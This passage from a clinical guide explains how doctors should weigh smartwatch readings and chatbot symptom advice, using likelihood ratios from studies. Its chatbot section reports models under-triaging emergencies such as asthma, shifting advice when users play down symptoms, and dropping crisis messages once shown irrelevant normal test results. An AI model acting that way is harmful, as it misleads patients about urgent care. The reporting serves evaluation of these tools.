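*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives likelihood ratios of 5.35 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert. A research letter in *JAMA* combined Apple's accuracy figures with a national health survey to estimate what an alert means at different ages (University of Utah, *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability*, 2026).

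An alert multiplies the odds that a patient has undiagnosed hypertension by 5.35, and the absence of an alert multiplies them by 0.64. Among eligible adults under 30, 14% have undiagnosed hypertension. An alert raises that probability to 47%, and the absence of one lowers it to just under 10%. Among adults aged 60 and over, the starting probability is 45%. An alert raises it to 81%, and the absence of one lowers it only to 34%.

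The same results for 1,000 people in each age group are:

| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, alert | 58 | 185 |
| Hypertension, no alert | 82 | 265 |
| No hypertension, alert | 66 | 42 |
| No hypertension, no alert | 794 | 508 |

An older adult who has had no alert therefore still has about a one-in-three chance of hypertension, more than twice the chance for a young adult with no watch data.

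The starting probability also differs between ethnic groups. Among non-Hispanic Black adults, it is 36%, rising to 75% with an alert and falling to 26% without one. Among Hispanic adults, it is 24%, rising to 63% with an alert and falling to 17% without one. Apple found no clinically meaningful difference in accuracy by race or skin tone after adjusting for factors such as age and weight. These gaps therefore come from how common undiagnosed hypertension is in each group, not from differences in the sensor's accuracy.

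The estimates for older people probably slightly overstate the probability after an alert. They match the results of using the same sensitivity and specificity at every age, but Apple found the feature more sensitive and less specific in people aged 60 and over. If its sensitivity in that group were 52% and its specificity 86% (figures chosen for illustration), an alert would raise the probability from 45% to 75%, and the absence of an alert would lower it to 31%.

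Apple's figures also cover only one 30-day period, but the feature makes a new assessment every 30 days. If each period carried an independent 7.7% chance of a false alarm, about 62% of people without hypertension would receive one within a year. The true share is probably much lower, because a person's pulse wave tends to look similar from month to month, but it is unlikely to stay at 7.7%. The clinician should ask how long the feature has been on and how many alerts it has sent.

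Many doctors outside the United States diagnose hypertension at a home average of 135/85. Using that threshold leads to the same practical conclusion. Apple's counts then give a sensitivity of 54%, a specificity of 88%, and likelihood ratios of about 4.5 for an alert and 0.53 for no alert.

Adam Bress, senior author of the *JAMA* letter, recommends following an alert with a careful cuff measurement in the clinic, then home monitoring or a 24-hour cuff to confirm the diagnosis. One clinic reading isn't enough to confirm or rule out hypertension, because some people have high pressure only in the clinic (white-coat hypertension) and others only outside it (masked hypertension). According to Lin, the alert encourages people to measure their pressure at home for seven days, so some patients will arrive with a week of cuff readings. If the cuff is validated and the patient used it correctly, those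 readings are much better evidence than the alert.

Confirming an alert is cheap and safe, so it makes sense to check every one, even in a young person whose chance of hypertension is below 50%. Checking rarely leads straight to a prescription at that age. Under the US guideline, a 25-year-old with an average blood pressure of 132/82 and a low risk of heart disease would first try lifestyle changes for three to six months.

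People who receive no alert still need blood pressure screening as often as before. The University of Utah gives the interval as every three to five years for adults under 40 without other risk factors, and every year from age 40. The feature isn't intended for pregnant women or people who already have a diagnosis, so clinicians should disregard the absence of an alert in either group.

### Oxygen saturation

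Oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Hemoglobin absorbs red and infrared light differently when it carries oxygen, so a sensor compares the absorption of each as blood pulses through the skin to estimate saturation. Hospital oximeters usually shine light through a fingertip, while a watch measures light reflected from the wrist, where the pulse signal is weaker.

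Movement disturbs the light signal that wearables use to estimate blood oxygen, and cold skin weakens it because the vessels narrow. Either can cause a falsely low reading. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and studies of hospital oximeters have found that they tend to read too high in people with darker skin. Falsely high readings are more dangerous because they can hide a real fall in oxygen.

*Accuracy of Apple Watch to Measure Cardiovascular Indices* (Khushhal, Mohamed and Elsayed, 2025) compared the watch's blood oxygen readings with those of a finger oximeter in 260 men with heart disease. At rest, the average readings differed by only 0.1 percentage points, and agreement was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After exercise, agreement fell to 0.92 overall and to 0.85 in patients with an irregular rhythm. The confidence interval for the 0.85 figure runs from 0.15 to 0.97, so agreement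 in those patients could be anything from very poor to excellent.

The study provides little evidence about how well the watch detects low oxygen, which is what a doctor needs it to do, because the patients' average saturation was about 97%. None of them had black skin. The researchers found no significant difference between patients with white and brown skin, but they appear to have compared the two groups' oxygen levels rather than the watch's errors. Technique probably also matters a great deal. With the arm supported, the largest errors were under 4 percentage points, whereas Khushhal and colleagues cite earlier studies with errors of up to 15 points, which could make a healthy person's 97% appear as 82%.

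If a patient who feels well has a single low oxygen reading, the clinician can warm the hand, let the patient rest and repeat the measurement with a medical finger oximeter. Testing a sample of arterial blood resolves any remaining doubt. Repeated dips at night deserve more attention, especially in someone who snores, but they may also occur because the patient was lying on the watch.

A normal oxygen reading shouldn't reassure anyone who is short of breath. Saturation can stay close to normal during a serious asthma attack or when there is a clot in the lung, and an ordinary oximeter can't distinguish carbon monoxide from oxygen in the blood.

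Frequent checking can also do harm. Jonathan Martin, a psychiatrist also interviewed by Berg, describes people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, who see their oxygen fall and panic, which may make their breathing worse. Such patients would probably do better with a plan for when to check and what to do about a low reading than with continuous monitoring.

### Sleep apnea alerts and sleep stages

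A sleep apnea alert deserves different weight from a chart of sleep stages, though both may appear in the same app. Wearables monitor indirect signs of interrupted breathing, such as small wrist movements or repeated drops in oxygen. Regulators have cleared some apnea alerts, and a sleep study, in a laboratory or with a recorder at home, can confirm or rule out the condition.

An alert from a cleared feature is a good reason to ask about loud snoring, pauses in breathing that a partner has noticed, and daytime sleepiness. If the history fits, or the alerts persist, the patient should have a sleep study. A patient who falls asleep at the wheel and whose partner has seen their breathing stop should have one even if the watch has sent no alert. As with hypertension alerts, a threshold set to avoid false alarms will miss some people who are ill.

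Sleep stages are harder to infer. Laboratories identify them mainly from brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. A watch records none of these and estimates the stages from movement and the pulse. It can also mistake lying still for sleep, which matters most in people with insomnia, who may lie awake for hours without moving.

The two doctors in Berg's article disagree about sleep monitoring. Chittalia urges caution with detailed sleep staging, while Martin considers monitoring generally good, including for sleep cycles and pauses in breathing, though less accurate than a sleep study. Neither cites data. Chittalia's view seems safer for individual decisions, because an estimate that is reasonable on average can still be wrong about a particular night.

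If a patient feels rested but the app shows only 20 minutes of deep sleep, there is nothing to investigate. A patient who sleeps badly deserves an assessment even if the app gives a sleep score of 90. For suspected insomnia, the history and a two-week sleep diary are more useful than the app's chart of sleep stages. Martin has also seen people, particularly those already prone to anxiety or perfectionism, become preoccupied with improving their scores. These patients may do better with the score switched off.

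### Glucose sensors in people without diabetes

Over-the-counter glucose sensors have a thin filament that sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells. This level lags blood glucose by several minutes, so the two can differ while glucose is rising or falling quickly. Pressure on the sensor during sleep can also cause a falsely low reading. Some wellness wearables estimate glucose without piercing the skin, which involves more inference, so their readings deserve less weight.

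Chittalia considers a continuous glucose sensor much more meaningful than a basic tracker for someone with diabetes. The sensor's readings are harder to interpret in people without diabetes. Their glucose normally rises after a meal, so a brief rise after a bowl of rice is not evidence of diabetes, and there is no accepted rule for diagnosing an illness from how high it peaks.

Glucose readings that stay high overnight and before breakfast are more informative, particularly if the patient has risk factors. They justify a blood test, either fasting glucose or HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. A patient with marked thirst, frequent urination or unexplained weight loss needs a prompt test whatever the sensor shows. A fingerstick taken at the time can establish whether a low sensor reading is real. Normal sensor readings don't replace a blood test that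 is due because of the patient's age, weight or family history.

### Resting heart rate and the personal baseline

Resting heart rate is the most direct measurement in this group. Khushhal and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.01 beats per minute between the Apple Watch and a chest strap, even though 70 of the 260 patients had an irregular rhythm. This agreement is unusually close. Other studies of heart patients that they cite found weaker agreement, including one in which it was 0.73 at rest. A watch may also miscount during AF or vigorous exercise, so the clinician should count an unexpected rate by hand or record an ECG.

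The best argument for paying attention to these readings is that a watch can show what is normal for one person. In Steinhubl's example, a patient's resting heart rate is usually 64 but has risen to 80. Suppose healthy people's resting rates average 70, with a standard deviation of 10. About one healthy person in six would then have a rate of at least 80. But if this patient's weekly average normally varies around 64 with a standard deviation of 3, a week at 80 is more than five standard deviations above normal. The population average and both standard deviations are invented, but they show how a change can be clear in one person's record while the value is still within the ordinary clinical range.

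The change doesn't identify its cause, however, because infection, anemia, an overactive thyroid, pregnancy, alcohol, stress, a new medication, loss of fitness and AF can all raise the resting heart rate. There is no established likelihood ratio for a rise of 16 beats per minute as a sign of any one of these, so even a real rise may add little to the probability of a particular illness.

Looking for changes also creates false alarms. If an app tracked ten measures that varied independently, and each fell outside its usual range on 5% of days by chance, at least one would be abnormal on 40% of days. The app can also miss a slow change. If it keeps updating the baseline, a rate that climbs over a year may never look unusual. The graph for the whole year is therefore more useful than today's comparison with the baseline, although a new watch or a software update can cause a sudden jump in the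 graph.

Chittalia also considers the trend over time more useful than a single reading. As a working rule, a change deserves a visit if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is in something the device measures fairly directly, such as resting heart rate.
- It has lasted about two weeks on the same device.
- It is well outside the person's usual variation. For resting heart rate, ten beats per minute is a reasonable starting point.
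- It has no ordinary explanation, such as a cold, heavy training or a new medication.

No trial has tested this rule or its cut-offs. Someone with breathlessness, fever or weight loss shouldn't wait two weeks for the trend to become clear. At the visit, clinicians should choose tests based on the history. For instance, they might order a blood count for fatigue and heavy periods, or a thyroid test for tremor and weight loss. If the pulse is irregular, the patient needs an ECG.

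### Composite scores

The case for a personal baseline is much weaker for composite scores such as "readiness" or "stress". If a readiness score drops from 85 to 60, the cause could be less sleep, a faster pulse or a change in the manufacturer's formula. Neither the patient nor the doctor can tell which from the score, and without published validation the doctor has no likelihood ratio to apply.

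The score can also lead a clinician to count the same evidence twice. A patient may report a low readiness score, poor sleep and a raised heart rate as three worrying signs, even though the app calculated the score partly from the other two.

The clinician should ask to see the measurements behind the score. If one of them shows a sustained change, the rule above applies to that measurement. If the measurements are ordinary and the patient feels well, the clinician can set the score aside without further tests. If the patient feels ill, the clinician should assess the symptoms as usual, however good the score is. The same applies to "fitness age" and calories burned, which Chittalia also treats with caution.

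The weights in this table are judgments based on the evidence above, and they assume that the patient has no red flags.

| Reading | Weight to give it | Confirming test | What a normal value does not exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple hypertension alert | Moderate; always check with a cuff | Clinic cuff, then home or 24-hour cuff | Hypertension, especially from age 60 |
| Cuffless blood pressure | Low; don't diagnose or adjust medication from it | Same as above | Hypertension, including at night |
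| Blood pressure from an inflating strap | Low to moderate, depending on validation and technique | Validated upper-arm cuff, at home or over 24 hours | Hypertension at other times of day |
| Oxygen saturation | Low for one reading; moderate if low values repeat at rest | Medical finger oximeter, then arterial blood if needed | Serious asthma, a clot in the lung or carbon monoxide poisoning |
| Sleep apnea alert from a cleared feature | Moderate; more if the history fits | Sleep study | Sleep apnea |
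| Sleep stages or sleep score | Very low | History and sleep diary; a sleep study if apnea is likely | Insomnia or sleep apnea |
| Over-the-counter glucose sensor | Low for peaks after meals; moderate for sustained high values | Fasting glucose or HbA1c; a fingerstick for lows | Diabetes in someone with symptoms or risk factors |
| Resting heart rate | Low for one reading; moderate for a sustained, unexplained change | Manual pulse and ECG, then tests guided by the history | Intermittent AF, infection, anemia or thyroid disease |
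| Composite score | None by itself; look at the measurements behind it | None for the score | Any illness |

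## Weighing advice from a chatbot or symptom checker

A chatbot usually responds to a patient's symptoms with a list of possible causes and advice on how soon to seek care. The list can add a diagnosis worth considering, and a wrong entry does little harm once the doctor has ruled it out. The advice on urgency needs a separate check, because a chatbot can name the right illness and still be wrong about how soon the patient needs care. ChatGPT Health made this mistake with the wheezing man, whose asthma was never in doubt.

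Language models can be much better at naming a relevant condition than at choosing the right level of care. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three of the language models that run chatbots. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but chose the right level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in only 56.3%.

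### How a good list gets lost

The same researchers then tested how much the models helped ordinary people. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of the three models or any source they would normally use at home, which for most meant internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, listed the conditions they had considered and chose a level of care. Those using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right level of care about as often.

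In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out relevant symptoms, and the person mentioned more later in only seven of those. Partly for this reason, the models suggested a relevant condition in just 66% to 73% of conversations. Many participants then left the correct suggestion out of their final answer.

A doctor can recover some of these lost suggestions by reading the chat. In this experiment, the chat was about twice as likely as the person's own conclusion to contain a relevant condition. But the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct.

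Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the same scenario, a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), in very similar messages. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. In the message that drew the correct answer, printed in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the user wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. If a chatbot's advice about a headache is reassuring, it is worth checking whether the patient mentioned how quickly the pain began.

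Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which date from 2024, so their results may not apply to newer models. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers argues that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. That is plausible, but a study that gives cases directly to a newer model doesn't measure how well people use it.

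There is better evidence that one cause of the problem persists. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on messages that revealed a patient's case in stages. Some messages lacked the facts needed to choose a level of care, such as a patient saying only that they feel dizzy. The models should have asked for those facts, but did so only 19% of the time. Usually they recommended a routine visit instead. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the rate of asking to 33.5%.

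*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests miss this weakness because they give the model a finished case, with the history already taken by someone else. It cites a classic study of new outpatients in which the referral letter and history alone led to the diagnosis doctors eventually accepted in 66 of 80 cases. A chatbot that answers without asking questions may therefore lack the most useful information for a diagnosis.

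### A chatbot that does take a history

Google's research chatbot AMIE was built to interview patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had it question patients by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that *The Lancet* published the study.

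Ninety-eight patients completed both the chat and the visit. Eight weeks later, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's answers reviewed the records and settled on a final diagnosis for each patient. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, among its first seven suggestions for 88 patients (90%), among its first three for 73 (75%), and first for 55 (56%).

These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. The patients' doctors received its list before the visit, and in 52 of the 98 cases the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgment that no test had confirmed. If a doctor adopted a suggestion from the list, the list would then appear correct. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those 52 cases, but it was still high in the 46 that a test had confirmed.

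Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which a physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the chats and noted one made-up statement. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

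The results provide little evidence about urgency advice, because clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. They also don't apply to a patient who typed two lines into a general chatbot and got an answer without being asked any questions. A doctor can check the transcript to see whether the chatbot asked about onset, medications and earlier illnesses. If it did, and the patient answered fully, its list deserves a closer look.

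Even a good list of possible diagnoses shouldn't change the probability of any illness on it. Suppose a chatbot mentions pulmonary embolism to 90% of people who have chest pain and a clot, and to 85% of people who have chest pain and no clot (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of the mention is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, so it barely changes the probability of a clot and is useful only as a reminder to consider one.

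### The dispute over missed emergencies

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) reviews earlier tests of the urgency advice given by older symptom checkers, which don't use language models. It reports that some outperformed laypeople and approached the accuracy of professionals, while others did worse than chance. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study of one AI symptom assessment tool that found less uncertainty among patients and more appropriate use of care. Because products differ so much, a result for one shouldn't be applied to another.

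The best-known figure for chatbots comes from an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then varied each version in 16 ways, changing the patient's race and sex, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care. Half of the 960 responses came from cases with a single correct level of care, and the results for those were as follows.

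| Correct level of care | Cases | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health triaged moderately urgent cases well but did badly on the least and most urgent ones. It over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 65% of responses, mostly by recommending a scheduled visit. It never sent these patients to the emergency department. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies, it under-triaged the patient by advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

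Those 64 responses came from only four cases and two illnesses, the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. If OpenAI's own evaluations contain mostly classic emergencies, this may partly explain why the company reports a correct emergency referral rate above 99% on them.

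Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) challenge the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the original experiment, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, was told to rely only on the message, and couldn't ask questions, which is not how patients use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro's team gave the original 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. On the four emergency cases, the share of responses that fell short of "go to the emergency department now" depended heavily on the format.

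| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Every answer counted in the 50% recommended same-day care, so the figure does not confirm the original result as it appears to. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The four-letter scale had no option between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the two language models that scored the answers put same-day advice in the less urgent category. A physician who reviewed a sample considered this advice safe for these cases.

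Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn the general claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation "rescues" triage. In their first, smaller experiment, natural messages improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. In the replication, which kept the facts of each case the same, natural messages with free-text answers reduced accuracy by 3.1 points.

Their reply doesn't rule out under-triage by ChatGPT Health, because they tested other models and ran each case only in its basic variant. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four cases in that variant. With the original prompt, the newer models also failed on the asthma case without measurements, sending the man to the emergency department in only four of 12 runs. Three physicians in the original study had chosen the emergency department, but the physician reviewer doubted that it was the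 only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences. However, the reviewer was judging advice to be seen that day, and neither side has defended waiting two days after four failed doses of a rescue inhaler.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, since it describes one product's answers about two illnesses in an artificial format. The 17% has the same narrow basis. The dispute doesn't undermine the specific warning about illnesses that are getting worse but don't yet look dramatic. It also gives clinicians a reason to read the chatbot's actual words, because a patient may report "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your glucose is high" as "it told me to see a doctor", leaving out the condition and the deadline.

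### When someone plays down the symptoms

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether a reassuring remark from family or friends would change the advice. It had a significant effect only in borderline cases, where physicians had accepted either of two neighboring levels of care. The advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses without the remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with it (13.3%). The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is presumably higher because the analysis compared each case with itself.

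The effect was less dangerous than the odds ratio suggests. In most borderline cases, a reassuring remark made no difference. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a reassuring remark stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

Other models may be more easily swayed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 variants of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, with no measurements included. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in seven of 16 asthma runs and nine of 16 ketoacidosis runs, and its answers varied most when someone had played down the symptoms.

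Patients often include such remarks in their prompts, for instance by writing that it's probably just stress or that their husband thinks they are overreacting. The clinician should then give any reassurance that follows even less weight, because the chatbot may be repeating what the patient wrote.

### Tests of more recent models

Several 2026 studies tested later models, with very different results. Hua and colleagues drew their cases from real online consultations and doctors' follow-up questions. GPT-5.5 rewrote this material as staged messages, which human reviewers checked. "Urgent" in this test meant care the same day or sooner. The table shows four of the 11 models, tested without special instructions. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published error rates.

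| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases called urgent | Likelihood ratio of "urgent" | Likelihood ratio of "not urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 6% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 18% | 4.6 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 10% | 8.0 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37% | 6% | 11 | 0.39 |

Models that rarely missed an urgent case tended to raise more false alarms. Advice to seek urgent care is therefore stronger evidence from a model that gives it less often, such as Llama 4 Scout, and advice to wait is stronger evidence from a model that recommends urgent care more readily, such as Gemini Flash Lite. But only 51 of the 269 test messages were urgent, so GPT-5.5's 16% miss rate represents eight cases. Hua and colleagues also limited the length of the answers, which may have cut off some recommendations, and they warn that the results don't support a fine ranking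 of the models. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medicine, missed 86% of the urgent cases, so a medical label doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will recognize them.

Chatbots also under-triaged some respiratory emergencies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 patient questions to three chatbots (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). For the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, the under-triage rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

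Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, report much better results from August. They gave six chatbots 50 cases in Chinese, half of them emergencies, and ran each case three times. Sensitivity for emergencies ranged from 93% to 100%, and specificity from 96% to 100%. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, missed none of the 25 emergencies, but with so few cases its true miss rate could be above 10%. Urological emergencies such as testicular torsion (a twisted testicle) also have striking symptoms, so they may be more like the classic emergencies that ChatGPT Health recognized than like a slowly worsening asthma attack.

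Two urologists judged that 3.1% of the 900 responses contained a dangerous error, one that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment. A patient whose chatbot correctly recommended an outpatient visit may still have followed unsafe advice while waiting for the appointment.

False alarms are more common in the milder cases that most people ask about. Kopka and colleagues tested 22 ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2, on 45 cases that real people had described online, asking about each ten times. An older model, o1-mini, was the most accurate at 74%, and newer models were not more accurate overall. GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode was wrong in 217 of 450 runs, and its advice was too urgent in 216 of those. Only 130 runs involved cases suited to self-care, so the model must have sent patients who needed an ordinary appointment to the emergency department in at least 86 of 300 runs. The set contained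 only two emergencies, too few to measure how often these models miss one.

The answer can also change when the patient asks again. In the urology test, the chatbots recommended the same level of care all three times in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the chatbot. In three of the 25 emergencies, Claude recommended less than emergency care at least once. In the respiratory test, clinical consistency between two rounds ranged from 85% to 94%.

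A worried patient may ask a chatbot the same question several times and remember only the mildest or most frightening answer. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of ten answers improved average accuracy by four points, because most errors were over-triage. This rule would be dangerous for a patient, because a single answer that missed an emergency would override nine that caught it. The clinician should ask whether the patient asked more than once and got different answers. If so, the chatbot's advice deserves little weight in either direction.

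### What "see a doctor" and "you can wait" are worth

Advice to see a doctor is almost uninformative by itself, because chatbots give it to nearly everyone. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025 for *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. A third of the questions were of low urgency, yet 97% of the 908 responses advised consulting a professional in some form. Even if every response to a high-urgency question did so, the likelihood ratio for high urgency would be only about 1.04. All four models recommended urgent care more often as urgency rose, so the useful information is how soon the chatbot told the patient to seek care.

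The value of "you can wait" depends on what share of emergencies the chatbot catches. Suppose 10,000 people have symptoms that carry a 5% chance of an emergency, and the chatbot correctly tells 90% of those without an emergency that they can wait. The two columns use sensitivities of 48%, from the original ChatGPT Health result, and 83%, from the newer models given the same prompt.

| | Sensitivity 48% | Sensitivity 83% |
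|---|---|---|
| Emergency, advised to go now | 240 | 415 |
| Emergency, advised to wait | 260 | 85 |
| No emergency, advised to go now | 950 | 950 |
| No emergency, advised to wait | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Chance of an emergency after "wait" | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of an emergency after "go now" | 20% | 30% |

The likelihood ratios for "wait" give the same results. They are 0.58 (0.52 ÷ 0.90) and 0.19 (0.17 ÷ 0.90). The first lowers the chance of an emergency from 5% to 3%, which would rarely change what a doctor does. The second lowers it to 1%, a meaningful change, but 85 people with an emergency would still be at home.

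When the starting chance of an emergency is higher, a chatbot's advice to wait is not enough to cancel an urgent assessment. For a patient with a 30% chance, that advice lowers it to 20% if it comes from the less sensitive chatbot and to 7.5% if it comes from the more sensitive one, and both are still too high.

The 90% specificity is an assumption, and the studies described above found both higher and lower values. A specificity of 80% would make little difference to the reassurance from "wait", which would reduce a 5% chance of an emergency to 3.3% or 1.1%, depending on the chatbot. It would matter more for alarming advice, since "go now" from the more sensitive chatbot would raise the chance to 18% instead of 30%. Most people whom a chatbot sends to the emergency department would therefore not have an emergency, but a chance of one in five or six is ample reason to assess them promptly.

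These calculations probably overstate what the advice adds, since the clinician's starting estimate already includes much of the same history. Sensitivity also varies widely around the average, depending on the illness. ChatGPT Health caught every stroke but recommended emergency care in only four of 32 asthma responses, a sensitivity of 12.5%. For an asthma attack like that one, the likelihood ratio of "you can wait" is 0.875 ÷ 0.90, or 0.97, so the advice leaves the estimate almost unchanged. A doctor is also unlikely to miss a typical stroke, so the chatbot's advice may be least useful for the patients who would benefit most from a second opinion.

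The advice is also based on the patient's condition at the time of the chat. A patient who asked about mild breathlessness on Monday may bring the answer on Wednesday, after getting worse. The clinician should check when the conversation took place and what has changed since, and ignore reassurance that predates a new symptom.

### When the chatbot reads the watch

Some patients bring a chatbot's interpretation of their wearable data, sometimes combined with their symptoms and medical records. In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu give ChatGPT Health and Fitbit's health coach as examples of products that turn such data into a continuing account of a person's health. They expect three main kinds of error in individual advice: incomplete answers caused by vague questions or missing context, misreadings of accurate data, and advice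 that doesn't suit the patient's circumstances. They also cite evidence that language models can have trouble with the order and timing of events and can invent details when data are noisy or incomplete. Their article is an argument about likely risks, and they call for studies to measure them.

The consistency figures from the urology and respiratory tests don't show how consistently a chatbot interprets watch data, because those chatbots received short written questions. A connected watch supplies months of readings that span software updates and have gaps, such as nights when the patient wasn't wearing it. The chatbot has to decide which period to summarize and what to compare it with, so its answers may vary more. As a rough check, a patient can ask the same question about the same dates in a new conversation. If the two answers disagree, the clinician should set both aside and look at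 the measurements. Agreement is less informative, since a chatbot can repeat the same mistake.

Giving a chatbot clinical measurements can make its advice better or worse. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, adding findings such as vital signs and laboratory results raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly by preventing over-triage of mild illness. Yet ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in none of its 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in five of the 16 when laboratory results were included, in one case describing the patient's normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. The newer models tested by Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent every ketoacidosis case with laboratory results to the emergency department.

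A second example concerned a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-help message in all 16 responses when it had only his account, but in none of the 16 when it was also given normal blood test results, which don't measure suicide risk. A normal resting heart rate or a good sleep score could plausibly have the same effect, though this experiment didn't include wearable data. Clinicians should ask what data the chatbot had, and be wary when its reassurance rests on a reading that has little to do with the symptom.

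An open question such as "does anything look wrong?" creates the opposite risk. In the earlier example of ten independent measures, at least one would fall outside its usual range on 40% of days by chance alone. Over a month, a chatbot looking for something unusual would almost certainly find it. A fluent explanation could then make one bad night and one fast pulse look like a pattern. The test for a sustained change in a fairly direct measurement applies to these findings too.

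The most tempting mistake is to treat an alert and a chatbot's comment on it as two findings. Suppose the 30-year-old woman with the overnight irregular-pulse alert pastes it into a chatbot, which replies that she may well have atrial fibrillation (AF). Her doctor now has a watch and a chatbot that seem to agree. But the likelihood ratio of the comment, once the doctor knows about the alert, is

probability of the comment given the alert and AF ÷ probability of the comment given the alert and no AF

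If the chatbot saw only the alert, it could not tell a true alert from a false one. It would make the same comment equally often in both cases, so the comment has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the alert it paraphrases. The alert alone raised her probability of AF from 0.1% to about 3%. A doctor who treated the comment as a separate test with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise that probability to 22% and might order weeks of monitoring.

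The same applies to reassurance. If the 70-year-old man with high blood pressure gets the same alert and a chatbot tells him that watches often raise false alarms, that general remark doesn't make his alert less likely to be true. Asking a second chatbot doesn't help either, because its answer would be based on the same alert.

The ratio can differ from 1 if the chatbot had information beyond the alert. It may have had the patient's symptoms, which the doctor already knows from the history, or an ECG the watch recorded during the episode. An ECG is new evidence, but the chatbot's opinion of it and the watch's automatic label are both based on the same 30-second recording.

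## A triage protocol for false alarms and missed illness

A likelihood ratio shows how far to adjust an estimate, but a clinic also needs a rule for what to do next. A healthy 30-year-old with a 3% chance of atrial fibrillation (AF) can wait for a routine appointment, but a patient with a 3% chance of having a stroke right now needs an ambulance. This protocol is for whoever deals with the patient first, whether a nurse on the telephone or a doctor in the room.

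1. Screen for red flags, using symptoms and signs alone. If there is one, arrange urgent assessment. A normal reading or a reassuring chat never lowers the urgency.
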